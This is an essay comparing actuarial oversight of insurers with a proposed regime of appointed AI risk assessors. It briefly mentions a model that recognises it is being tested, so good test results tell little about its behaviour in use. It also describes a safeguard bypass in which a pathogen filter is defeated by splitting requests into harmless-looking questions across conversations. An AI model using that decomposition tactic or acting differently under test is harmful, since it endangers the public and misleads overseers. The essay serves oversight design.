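An employed actuary hears about problems early. Someone from the claims department may mention over lunch that a backlog is growing, weeks before it shows up in the data. But the employee's salary, bonus and promotion all come from the company, so an employee who upsets it could lose all their work. A consultant with ten clients of equal size would lose a tenth of their work by upsetting one, but mostly sees what the client hands over and may not know what else to ask for.

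The consultant's advantage would be smaller in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. An assessor with four of them as clients would lose a quarter of its work by upsetting one, and might lose more if the other three heard about it. A consulting firm that also sold developers security advice would risk losing that business too.

In Canada, an insurer can appoint either an employee or a consultant as its actuary. The regulator, OSFI, expects every insurer to hire another actuary to review the appointed actuary's work at least once every three years, with a shorter review each year that covers any material changes. The reviewer can't have worked for the insurer in the previous three years or own its shares. If the appointed actuary is a consultant, the reviewer must come from a different firm. The insurer must change reviewers at least every six years, and OSFI receives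 the full report.

The reviewer still depends on the company for the fee. OSFI also expects the two actuaries to discuss planned changes of method during the year, which should improve the work but may make the reviewer reluctant to criticise a method they have already discussed. Regulators have stronger options when they are worried. The Canadian Superintendent can appoint a different actuary to value an insurer's liabilities and charge the insurer for the work. APRA can order a review by someone other than the appointed actuary, also at the insurer's expense, and receives the report at the same time as the insurer.

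For a frontier developer, an employee seems the better choice for the named post, because much of the evidence is inside the company, including unreleased models, failed tests and arguments among staff about what the tests mean. But developers often pay their staff partly in shares, and an engineer with $3 million in company stock has a strong reason to hope a launch goes ahead. The assessor would therefore need at least the rule that OSFI applies to reviewers. The outside reviewer would have to examine each major model before its release, since a three-year cycle would miss several generations. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the reviewer.

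### A safeguard that fails before a launch

Suppose that nine days before a developer plans to release a model, the developer's appointed assessor tests a filter meant to stop the model from helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The filter blocks 98 of 100 direct requests. When the assessor splits each request into harmless-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, the filter blocks only 31 of the 100. The safety team had tested only direct requests, and the decision to launch relies on that team's result.

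The assessor could find this only with access to the unreleased model and its filter. A right to "records", as in the Canadian Act, would not be enough. The developer would also have to provide computing time for tests, and staff would have to explain how the filter works. If the assessor had to ask the launch team for permission to run each test, the team could delay an awkward test until after the release.

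Under a version of the Canadian rule, the assessor would write to the chief executive that Tuesday and send the directors a copy. The law would need a new trigger, because the Canadian one concerns harm to the company's finances, and a model with a broken filter might be very profitable. The duty could begin when the assessor reasonably believes that a safeguard the launch depends on does not work as the developer has described. Under this standard, borrowed from Britain, the assessor would not need to prove that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

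The chief executive could take suitable action by postponing the launch, or by having engineers repair the filter and letting the assessor test it again. A promise to release the model on time and repair the filter two weeks later is harder to judge. An insurer can often rebuild a weak reserve gradually, but an attacker could misuse the model on the day it is released. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could never take them back. The law should therefore say that a promise to repair a safeguard after release does not count as suitable action.

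The deadlines would also have to be much shorter. The ten business days allowed by the American and Australian rules would end five days after the launch. Seventy-two hours, the limit for a referral in the FRONTIER Act now before the US Congress, would end on Friday and leave the regulator six days before the launch. If the company had not acted by then, the assessor would send the report to the regulator and tell the directors. The developer could also be required, as in Australia, to report that it had rejected the assessor's advice. The regulator could then compare the two accounts.

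Someone at the regulator would have to understand the test results within those six days and have the power to stop the launch. None of these rules gives an appointed actuary a veto over an insurer's decisions, so the actuary relies on a regulator that can act on a warning. Without such a regulator, the AI assessor's report would be useful mainly to investigators after something had gone wrong.

The developer might dismiss the assessor before the report goes out. Under the British rules, the assessor would still have a duty to report, and would also have to tell the regulator about anything important connected with the dismissal. Under the Canadian rules, a successor would have to ask for the assessor's written account before taking the job, but could start after 15 days without a reply. A developer in a hurry might also launch before appointing a successor. A simple remedy would be to forbid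 any launch while the post is vacant.

The assessor might have signed off the filter a week before discovering the problem. The American rule on errors would then apply if the assessor had relied on a faulty log, such as one that counted blocked requests twice, but not if someone had invented a new attack after the assessor signed. For an AI model, a new attack matters at least as much as an old mistake in the data, so both should trigger a report.

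### What AI staff can do now

Today the same employee would have some protection for speaking up but no comparable duty to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

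The developer must not punish such an employee or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A disclosure about the failed filter might well qualify for protection. The Act requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a launch that relied on the old test result could break it. But the employee could decide to say nothing. The protection covers only employees, so an outside consultant would not have it.

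The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can go straight to a public authority. If their employer then dismisses them, the employer must show that it had another reason. The directive protects contractors and self-employed people as well as employees, so it would cover an outside assessor. Like SB 53, it leaves individuals to decide whether to report.

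Deciding whether to report a danger to the authorities can be very hard. An employee who does so by choice may look disloyal to colleagues, and may wonder whether someone more senior has already weighed the danger. An appointed assessor could tell colleagues that the law required the report, and could lose the right to sign by keeping quiet.

A duty to tell the regulator can also create problems. Engineers may stop telling the assessor about doubtful results if they expect every conversation to reach the regulator. An assessor who fears punishment for silence may report every minor fault, and the regulator could then miss a serious one, such as a broken filter. An assessor may also avoid looking for problems if the duty covers only those the assessor believes exist. The Canadian sequence reduces the first two problems by letting the company fix faults before the regulator hears of them. Addressing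 the third requires a list of tests that the assessor must carry out before every launch.

Actuarial law places this duty on a named person with access to all the evidence. Putting it on every employee would be a mistake, because most see only a small part of that evidence. Other staff at an AI developer could keep the protections they have now, with a useful addition borrowed from Canada that would stop anyone from suing them for answering the assessor's questions in good faith.

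## From claims data to a signed opinion on reserves

The work behind an actuary's opinion on reserves usually begins with a table of past payments.

### Projecting what an insurer still owes

The chain ladder is one of the most common methods. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, Friedland's textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, also calls it the development technique. The actuary groups accidents by the year they happened, then adds up what the insurer had paid on each group by the end of each later year. The table shows an invented insurer's running totals, in millions of dollars, at the end of year 3. In this simplified example, the insurer finishes paying for each group after three periods.

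| Accidents in | Paid after one period | Paid after two | Paid after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | | |

The actuary has to fill in the blanks. Payments grew by a factor of 1.5 between the first and second periods, from 100 to 150 for year 1 and from 110 to 165 for year 2. Only year 1 has reached the third period, and its payments grew by a factor of 1.1, from 150 to 165.

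If later years follow the same pattern, year 2 will end at 165 × 1.1 = 181.5. The insurer has already paid 165 of that, so it owes another 16.5. Year 3 has two periods to go and will end at 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198, of which 78 is unpaid. The insurer therefore owes $94.5 million for the two years.

Suppose the actuary instead expects the second factor to be 1.2, perhaps because courts have begun to award more for the serious injuries that take longest to settle. Year 2 would end at 198 and year 3 at 216, and the insurer would owe $129 million. The estimate would rise by more than a third, although the past payments are the same. The second factor also has the least evidence behind it, because it is based on a single year's payments.

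Real tables are larger, and actuaries usually add a "tail factor" for payments that come after the table ends. They also have several years of factors to average, which helps only if the years are similar. Friedland tracks reported claims, which are payments so far plus the claims staff's estimates for open cases, for private car insurance across the United States. Over five years, the factor from 12 to 24 months stayed between 1.159 and 1.184. In the textbook's example of one insurer's car injury claims, the same factor ranged from 1.59 to 2.36. That insurer had $18.6 million of reported claims for its latest year, which would grow to about $30 million a year later at the lowest factor and about $44 million at the highest.

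The actuary needs more than arithmetic to choose between those figures. The insurer in the example had hired new claims managers and installed systems to settle claims faster, and a change in the law had capped injury awards. The highest factor came from a year before most of this happened. Friedland recommends talking to the claims department and then checking whether the data support what its managers say. Here the data partly support them, since the insurer had closed 15% of 2002's reported claims after 12 months, but 27% of 2008's.

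Faster payment can badly distort a chain-ladder estimate. Suppose a new computer system led the invented insurer to pay $10 million of year 3's claims in December instead of January. Without the new system, the table would show $110 million paid so far instead of $120 million, and the method would project $181.5 million (110 × 1.65) instead of $198 million (120 × 1.65). The estimate is $16.5 million too high because the insurer paid some claims a few weeks earlier.

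### A range, and an opinion on the manager's figure

Since several assumptions may be defensible, an actuary can give a range of reasonable estimates alongside or instead of a single figure. For the invented insurer, suppose the actuary is confident of the first factor and would accept a second anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15. The reasonable estimates then run from about $77 million to $112 million. The final cost could still fall outside that range, because the range covers only what a competent actuary might estimate and doesn't allow for every way the claims could turn out.

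American regulators began to require a signed opinion on reserves in the mid-1970s, after several property and casualty insurers had failed. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), which sets the professional rules for these opinions, states that the signatory was at first a "qualified loss reserve specialist". By 1990 regulators required a qualified actuary.

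The signatory now states that the reserves meet the state's insurance laws, follow accepted actuarial standards and make "a reasonable provision" for unpaid claims and the cost of handling them. This model wording comes from the NAIC's *2025 P&C Statement of Actuarial Opinion Instructions* (2025), a draft of the regulators' requirements. The actuary also names the company officer who supplied the data and confirms that the actuary checked it for reasonableness and consistency. If a non-actuary's modelling supports a material part of the reserves, the actuary has to name that person and describe the work.

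An opinion can take five forms, each with a code letter that the regulator receives as data. The examples assume the range of $77 million to $112 million.

| Form | When the actuary gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (R) | The reserve is within the actuary's range | The insurer sets aside $94.5 million |
| Deficient or inadequate (I) | The reserve is below the lowest reasonable amount, which the actuary must state | The insurer sets aside $70 million |
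| Redundant or excessive (E) | The reserve is above the highest reasonable amount, which the actuary must state | The insurer sets aside $120 million |
| Qualified (Q) | The actuary can't give an opinion on one part of the reserves but can on the rest | Nobody can yet estimate a batch of pollution claims |
| No opinion (N) | The data or analysis is too poor to support a conclusion | Half the payment records are missing |

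Opinions that reserves are excessive are very rare, according to *How (and why) to read a NAIC U.S. Statement of Actuarial Opinion*, a guide from the consulting firm Huggins Actuarial. An actuary may ignore an item that can't be estimated if it is unlikely to be material. An actuary who gives separate opinions on different parts of the reserves must also give one on the total, so a company can't present favorable opinions on several parts without one on the whole.

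A reserve of $78 million and one of $111 million would both receive an R, though the first leaves the insurer much more exposed. The actuary must also say whether there are significant risks of "material adverse deviation", that is, of claims exceeding the reserve by an amount that matters. The actuary chooses that amount, called the materiality standard, states it in dollars and explains the choice. It might be a percentage of the reserves or the loss that would cause the regulator to intervene.

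Under the Actuarial Standards Board's test, the actuary adds the materiality standard to the reserve and should report a significant risk if the sum is still within the range of reasonable estimates. With a reserve of $94.5 million and a standard of 10% of reserves, the sum is about $104 million, which is inside the range, so the answer is yes. If the actuary instead chooses $20 million, the shortfall that would bring this insurer to the edge of regulatory action, the sum is $114.5 million, which is just outside the range, and the actuary may answer yes or no. A reader who sees only the answer could easily misunderstand it, which is a good reason to make actuaries disclose the standard.

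Appointed actuaries must also describe the main risks specific to the company. The NAIC tells them to leave out broad statements about the economy, the courts or politics, because these would apply to any insurer. A separate, confidential report must show the analysis, from the basic data to the conclusions, in enough detail for another actuary to evaluate it. The company keeps the report and working papers available to regulators for seven years.

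The opinion doesn't certify that the insurer can pay its claims. The standard doesn't generally require the actuary to examine whether the assets behind the reserves are adequate, so an insurer could receive a "reasonable" opinion and still be close to failure because it has lost money on its investments.

### When later payments test the estimate

An actuary who estimates $94.5 million at the end of year 3 also predicts that the insurer will pay $76.5 million in year 4, with $16.5 million going to year 2's accidents and $60 million to year 3's. Suppose the insurer instead pays $93 million, because payments on year 2's accidents grew by a factor of 1.2 rather than 1.1. Within twelve months, everyone who receives the figures can see that the estimate was $16.5 million short.

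The actuary then has to decide what the miss implies for year 3's accidents, on which the insurer has now paid $180 million. If the last factor is 1.1, another $18 million is due, and if it is 1.2, another $36 million. The average of the two years' experience is 1.15, which gives $27 million and would be too low again if the factor stays at 1.2. Friedland describes a trade-off between stability, which comes from averaging many years, and responsiveness, which comes from relying on the latest ones. An actuary who reacts to every bad year will change the estimate because of chance variation, while one who waits for five years of evidence may underestimate the reserve in all five.

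Regulators require this comparison. In the United States, the actuary's report must show how the estimate has changed since the previous year and explain any material change. If the error in earlier reserves proves unusually large relative to the insurer's surplus (its assets minus its liabilities), the actuary must explain it in the opinion itself. The NAIC's guidance to actuaries also covers persistent adverse development, in which estimates prove too low year after year. An insurer's annual statement includes a schedule of how its past claims have developed, so the regulator can check the record without relying on the actuary's account.

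EU rules require insurers to compare their best estimates regularly with what happened and correct their methods or assumptions if the errors are systematic, according to *Comparison against experience*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Insurers must do this at least once a year and whenever there are signs that the data or methods no longer fit, according to EIOPA's *Valuation of technical provisions*.

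Reserve estimates can be checked much sooner for some kinds of insurance than for others. By the end of 2007, American insurers had paid 91% of the estimated cost of that year's damage to cars, according to industry figures in Friedland's textbook. For medical malpractice, they had paid 1% of the estimated cost for that year and only 4% for the year before. Of the 2007 malpractice estimate, 93% was an allowance for claims that hadn't yet reached insurers or might grow. An actuary who signs an opinion on malpractice reserves may have changed jobs before anyone can tell whether the estimate was good.

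### Capital rules that act on the number

A visible error in the reserve matters partly because it affects the insurer's capital, the assets it holds beyond what it owes. When an insurer raises its reserve by $10 million, its capital falls by roughly the same amount before tax. Insurance regulators set minimum capital levels, so a reserve increase can lead them to intervene.

American states once required every insurer to hold the same amount of capital, whatever its size or risks. A wave of insolvencies in the 1980s discredited that approach. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* cites a government count of 176 failures among life and health insurers from 1975 to 1990, 80% of them after 1982. In the 1990s the states adopted formulas that require larger or riskier insurers to hold more capital. One risk the formulas account for is that an insurer has underestimated what it owes on policies it has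 already sold.

The formula produces a figure called the authorized control level, and the regulator's duties depend on how the insurer's capital compares with it. The New York law *Risk-based capital for property/casualty insurance companies* sets four levels. Suppose the invented insurer has $60 million of capital and an authorized control level of $20 million.

| Capital below | In the example | What follows |
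|---|---|---|
| 2 times the control level | $40 million | The insurer must submit a plan to fix the problem within 45 days |
| 1.5 times | $30 million | The regulator must also examine the insurer and issue a corrective order |
| 1 times | $20 million | The regulator may take the insurer over |
| 0.7 times | $14 million | The regulator must take the insurer over, with narrow exceptions |

With $60 million in capital, the insurer has three times the control level, and the regulator has no reason to intervene. If its actuary then concludes that the second factor should be 1.2 instead of 1.1, the insurer has to add $34.5 million to its reserve. Ignoring tax and any change in the control level, this one change reduces its capital to $25.5 million, below two of the four levels, and the regulator must issue a corrective order.

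The levels also give the actuary's signed opinion a practical use. An insurer might keep its reserve at $94.5 million and report $60 million of capital even though its actuary's lowest reasonable estimate is now $120 million. The actuary would have to sign a deficient opinion and state the $120 million estimate, which would give the superintendent an obvious starting point for checking the insurer's capital report. Under New York law, a superintendent who determines that a capital report is inaccurate must correct it, and the corrected ratio can trigger the same interventions, subject to a hearing if the insurer objects.

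An insurer whose capital is still between two and three times the control level must also submit a plan if its claims and expenses exceed 120% of its premiums. At the two upper levels of intervention, the superintendent may limit how much business the insurer writes. The law largely removes the regulator's choice only at the lowest level, to protect policyholders from an official who would rather delay, perhaps because closing a large local employer would be unpopular.

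In the EU, Solvency II, or *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), requires insurers to hold enough capital to absorb a year's losses with 99.5% confidence. If its estimates are right, an insurer that holds exactly this amount has a 1-in-200 chance of losing more than that in the next year. For policies already sold, this capital covers only unexpected losses, since the reserve is supposed to cover the expected ones. If the reserve is too low, the insurer has to use some of its capital to pay expected claims.

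An EU insurer must tell its supervisor as soon as it falls below the Solvency Capital Requirement, or sees a risk of doing so within three months. According to EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, it then has two months to submit a recovery plan and six months to comply again. The supervisor can extend the six-month deadline by three months, or by up to seven years after a market crash or a major catastrophe. If the insurer falls below a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement, it has one month to submit a plan and three months to comply, according to EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*.

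Rules like these make the estimate important, but they also give managers a stronger reason to want it low. With capital of $42 million, the invented insurer would be only $2 million above the level at which it has to submit a plan. Its finance chief might then push for a second factor of 1.09, since each increase of 0.01 in the factor adds about $3.5 million to the reserve. The rules on appointment and dismissal matter most when an insurer is this close to the threshold.

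### An AI opinion in the same five forms

An AI risk assessor could use the same five forms, starting from a figure that the developer is responsible for. Suppose the developer states that its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The assessor could call that figure reasonable, too low or too high. If it chose too low or too high, it would have to give the nearest reasonable figure. A developer will seldom overstate the risk if a high figure delays its product, so findings that the figure is too high would probably be as rare as they are in insurance.

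"Reasonable" would be a much weaker finding than it is for reserves, however. In the invented insurer's case, the highest reasonable estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest. In the earlier weapon example, the yearly probability ran from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37, so the highest figure was more than 700 times the lowest. An assessor with that range would have to pass a developer that claimed 1 in 20,000 and another that claimed 1 in 50. (Actuaries have methods for losses with little history, but those ranges are wide as well.)

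The assessor should therefore publish the range, and regulators should pay most attention to its upper end. The actuaries' test for material adverse deviation supports this. If the government had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 and that figure lay inside the assessor's range, the assessor would have to report a significant risk that the model exceeds the limit, even if the developer's own number was lower and reasonable.

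A qualified opinion would suit an assessor who can estimate the danger from weapons but has no sound way to estimate the chance that people lose control of the model. Actuaries can leave out an item they can't estimate if it is unlikely to be material. In this case, the omitted item might be the largest risk, so a regulator shouldn't treat a qualified opinion as a pass. The assessor could give separate opinions on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but under the actuaries' rule would also need to give one on the total.

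An honest assessor might have to give no opinion on some models because the evidence supports no conclusion. If a model often recognises when it is being tested, for example, its good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The law would have to count "no opinion" against the developer, because otherwise a company with worrying results could do better by collecting less evidence. Similarly, New York treats an insurer that fails to file its capital report on time as if it had fallen to the second level of intervention, unless the insurer explains the failure satisfactorily or files within ten days.

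### What would replace capital

Having $50 billion in the bank, or a large insurance policy, does not make a developer less likely to release a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Permission to train, release or keep running the model would therefore have to depend on the assessor's number.

A government could copy the graded levels. Using invented thresholds, it might require a developer to submit a plan for better safeguards if the upper end of the assessor's range exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year. Above 1 in 1,000, the developer could offer the model only to vetted customers. Above 1 in 100, the regulator would have to block the release or order the model's withdrawal. The last step should be mandatory, as it nearly is for insurers, because officials will face intense pressure to make an exception for a popular product.

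Under these thresholds, the developer could not release the model with an upper estimate of 1 in 37. It could strengthen the safeguards or pay for tests that narrow the range. If testing showed that an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards was no higher than the central estimate of 25%, the upper estimate would fall to about 1 in 110. That would allow a limited release, so the developer would have a reason to test.

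The weakness is that the decision depends so much on how wide the assessor makes the range. If one assessor allowed for a factor of three at each step and another for a factor of two, the second would get an upper end of 1 in 125 instead of 1 in 37. Both ranges might be defensible, yet a model would be withheld under the first and released to vetted customers under the second. Professional standards could reduce such differences, but they couldn't provide evidence of which assessor was right, as an insurer's later payments do for actuaries.

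The regulator can still test part of the estimate this way. Before a release, the assessor could predict how many of 100 skilled attempts to get past the safeguards will succeed each month, and the regulator could pay an outside team to make the attempts. If the assessor predicted five successes and the team had 30, it would be clear within weeks that this part of the estimate was wrong. If the result exceeded the prediction by a set margin, the law could automatically suspend the permission until the assessor signed a new opinion.

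This would not test the rest of the estimate, including how many groups want such a weapon and how much the model would help them. Insurers' deadlines would again be too long. New York gives an insurer 45 days to submit its plan and the superintendent another 60 to respond, and in those 105 days an unsafe model could reach hundreds of millions of people. The restriction would have to take effect before the plan and any hearing.

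## Estimating disasters with little or no loss history

The chain ladder works because an insurer has already paid thousands of claims much like the ones it still owes. An insurer that covers a new kind of business, or houses on a coast that has had no major hurricane for decades, has far fewer relevant claims to work from. Its actuary can combine the short record with a larger one from elsewhere, or use a catastrophe model, which is a computer simulation of many possible disasters and the losses each would cause.

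### How much weight a short record deserves

An insurer has covered 750 taxis in one city for three years and received 270 claims, or 12 a year for every 100 taxis. The national average is 10. The city's roads may be more dangerous than most, or the insurer may have had bad luck. Credibility theory tells the actuary how far to move from the national rate towards the local one:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate

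Z is the weight on the insurer's own record and runs from 0 to 1. The most widely used method sets Z to the square root of n/1,082, where n is the number of claims, with a maximum of 1. With 270 claims, Z is almost exactly one half, so the actuary would estimate 11 claims per 100 taxis.

Actuaries usually give a claims record full weight when there is a 90% chance that the observed rate is within 5% of the true one. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) derives the number of expected claims this requires. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, a record with n expected claims has a standard deviation of √n. Under a normal approximation, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. Setting 1.645√n equal to 0.05n gives n = (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

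The derivation also assumes that every claim costs the same. If some taxi accidents cost $500 and others $500,000, the actuary needs more claims to be equally sure of the total cost. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers write in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium* that early work on credibility mostly ignored this problem. The 90% and the 5% are conventions too. An actuary who wanted a 98% chance of being within 1% would need about 54,000 claims.

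The formula is little help for rare disasters. A record with one event gets a weight of 3%, and a record with no events gets zero, in which case the actuary's estimate is the wider rate. Atkinson suggests choosing the rate the actuary would use without any experience data. He also warns that the method treats the wider rate as fully reliable, even if it comes from insurers with quite different customers.

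An actuary can use a record with no disasters to estimate an upper limit on their yearly probability. Suppose a port has gone five years without a disaster. If the years are independent and the yearly probability, p, is constant, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. At 95% confidence, five years without a disaster therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 45%.

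The calculation is the same as the one for the AI model that refused 1,000 dangerous requests, but with five trials instead of 1,000. To lower the limit to 1% a year, the actuary would need about 300 event-free years, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. The risk would not stay constant that long, because people would rebuild the port many times. No sensible actuary would use 45% as the estimate, since it is only an upper limit. But to get a much lower limit, the actuary needs some other kind of evidence, such as evidence about how a disaster at the port would happen.

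### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, many American insurers estimated hurricane losses mainly from past claims and their underwriters' judgement. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reports that the industry based its worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989, mostly in South Carolina. According to Insurance & Technology, people had come to believe that a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion.

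Reinsurers often knew only the total value of the property an insurer covered in each state. An executive at the broker Aon recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that county figures would have seemed "crazy granular". With state totals alone, a reinsurer could not tell an insurer covering 10,000 houses on the beach from one covering 10,000 inland.

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida near Homestead, south of Miami, on 24 August 1992. Within hours, a small modelling firm called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, according to the firm's own history of the storm (Churney and Ma, 2012). AIR's founder, Karen Clark, faxed the figure to about 30 clients, most of them reinsurers in London. One bet her £5 that the storm would not cost the industry more than $6 billion, she recalled in Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones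 Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022).

Insured losses came to about $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) gives an official count of at least 11 insolvent insurers, while the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993. The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007).

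AIR's figure was about 16% too low, but it was far closer than the industry's early guesses, and reinsurers soon began to use catastrophe models widely. However, the storm tested only part of AIR's model. When AIR ran the model, it already knew roughly where Andrew had landed and how strong it was, so it only had to estimate the damage and the insured cost, which it did well. That success was not evidence that AIR knew how often such a storm would strike, which is what an insurer most needs to know when it sets a price.

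Three months later, Clark (1992) told actuaries in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was not the "Big One" and should not have surprised them. Florida's population has since grown by about 72%, and building costs have risen. Insurance Journal reports that modellers now estimate the same storm on the same track would cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion, and a direct hit on Miami more than $200 billion. An actuary who averaged past losses would therefore badly underestimate future ones, even if the weather repeated itself exactly.

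### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

To build a hurricane model, modellers first use the historical record and their knowledge of the atmosphere to estimate how often storms arrive, where they come ashore, and how strong and wide they are. A computer then uses these estimates to simulate thousands of years of storms. Most match no storm on record, but all should be physically possible.

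Next, the model calculates the local intensity of each storm, which for a hurricane is mainly the wind speed at each insured building. It then estimates the damage. If the wind reaches 130 mph at a $400,000 house, and engineers have found that houses of that type lose an average of 20% of their value at that speed, the expected damage is $80,000. Finally, the model applies the terms of the policy. If the owner must pay the first $8,000, the insurer owes $72,000. The model repeats this for every insured building in the storm's path, adds up the losses and goes on to the next storm.

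Small errors early in this sequence can become large by the end. Wind damage rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast that is 10% too low on wind speed understates the potential damage by about 27%, according to *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026). Errors in the insurer's records also matter. If they list wooden houses as concrete, even an excellent model will produce a precise but wrong estimate.

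The result is a table of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Real tables have many thousands of rows. This invented one has three:

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate hurricane | 0.10 | $1 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Severe hurricane | 0.02 | $10 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Extreme hurricane | 0.005 | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| All events | | | $0.55 billion |

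The average yearly loss is $0.55 billion, which the insurer has to collect in premiums before it pays any expenses. The extreme hurricane accounts for 45% of that, although it is expected only once every 200 years. If modellers decide that its true rate is 0.01 rather than 0.005, the average rises by 45% to $0.80 billion. Doubling the rate of the moderate hurricane would raise the average by only 18%.

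The extreme hurricane's rate is also the hardest to check. A century of records should include about ten moderate hurricanes, enough to show whether 0.10 is roughly right. The chance of a century without an extreme hurricane is about 61% if the rate is 0.005 and about 37% if it is 0.01. A century without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower rate, and the choice between the two rates changes premiums by $250 million a year.

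The same table also gives the loss for a given return period. A rate of 0.005 is almost exactly a 0.5% chance a year, so the 200-year loss, the level that EU capital rules use, is $50 billion. If modellers halved the extreme hurricane's rate, the average loss would fall by less than a quarter, but the 200-year loss would fall to $10 billion. The change would be smoother in a table with thousands of rows, but the capital an insurer needs can still depend heavily on a few rates that nobody has been able to observe.

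Physics can help hurricane modellers. Nguyen and Orfanos point out that credibility theory averages past experience, while a catastrophe model extrapolates beyond it. The equations for air, heat and water allow storms stronger than any on record, so a model that solves them can simulate one.

They contrast this with AI weather models, which learn patterns from past weather. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained such a model, FourCastNet, on data without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above, and it failed to forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms only from the Atlantic, the model did much better there, because it could apply what it had learned from the Pacific.

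Evidence about a disaster that a place has never suffered can come from places that have suffered it, or from well-tested laws about how it happens. No place has a long record of advanced AI for an AI risk assessor to draw on, and no equations predict what a larger model will be able to do nearly as reliably as the laws of physics predict physical events. The assessor can still borrow the sequence of steps, but would have to estimate many of the numbers from tests and expert judgement.

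### Who builds the models and who checks them

Meteorologists, engineers, statisticians and programmers mostly build hurricane models, while actuaries mostly use them. Actuaries need to understand a model well enough to recognise when it doesn't suit the insurer's business, and the Actuarial Standards Board has a standard for doing this. But an actuary can't usually judge whether the wind equations are right, and private modelling firms keep their code secret from competitors.

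Florida has had to deal with this problem because the models affect what millions of people pay to insure their homes. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, partly to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". The law (*Fla. Stat.* 627.0628) gives the Commission 12 unpaid members. Three are actuaries, including one from a large home insurer. Five are university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer design, meteorology and structural engineering. The other four are the state's insurance consumer advocate and the heads, or their representatives, of the state's hurricane fund, public insurer and emergency service.

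A modelling firm has to show that its model meets 38 standards, which the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out in six groups:

| Group | What the standards cover |
|---|---|
| General | The scope of the model, the qualifications of its builders and their use of AI |
| Meteorological | How often storms occur, how strong they are and how their winds behave |
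| Statistical | Fit with past data, sensitivity to assumptions and uncertainty |
| Vulnerability | Damage to buildings and contents |
| Actuarial | Policy terms and insured losses |
| Computer | Design, testing, revision and security of the software |

For each group, an expert from the firm must certify in writing that the model complies. The firm must also show how well the model reproduces the losses from known hurricanes.

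A Professional Team of 11 specialists, led by a statistician, does most of the checking. It consists of three meteorologists, two statisticians, two computer scientists, two experts in building damage and two actuaries. The team sends the firm a list of questions and then visits its offices, where it can examine the code, the data and all the insurance claims the firm has received since its last application. Team members also supervise a run of the model in "real time", in case the firm has adjusted the model solely to produce the results it wants the Commission to see.

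The Commission turned to visits because firms would not reveal trade secrets at public meetings, which competitors could attend. At the end of a visit, team members must confirm that they have deleted any confidential material from their computers. The firm can remove trade secrets from the team's report. If the team disagrees that a passage is secret, officials keep it in a sealed envelope and open it at a closed meeting of the Commission. Officials must record that meeting, and members can vote only in public. An AI developer that cites commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold its safety evidence from outsiders would have to explain why a similar arrangement couldn't work.

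An insurer can't alter a Commission-accepted model that it uses to justify its home insurance rates. This prevents a company from running a respected model and then adjusting the result. But the law doesn't specify which accepted model the insurer must use, and the Commission accepted models from six organisations under its 2023 standards. If a firm or the Commission finds a sufficiently serious error in an accepted model, the Commission suspends its acceptance at once. The firm then has 60 days to correct the model or lose acceptance, subject to an appeal.

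Under the law, the Commission decides whether models are accurate and reliable, but the law doesn't define either word. The Commission considers a model accurate if it meets the Commission's standards, and accepts that this can't mean an exact match with known facts. It considers a model reliable if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. A model could pass both tests and still have the wrong rate for the rarest storms. The three firms that estimated the loss if Hurricane Andrew struck today all have accepted models, but one estimated $70 billion and the other two about $100 billion. Public review can catch careless work, hidden adjustments and poor science, but honest experts will still disagree where the evidence is inconclusive.

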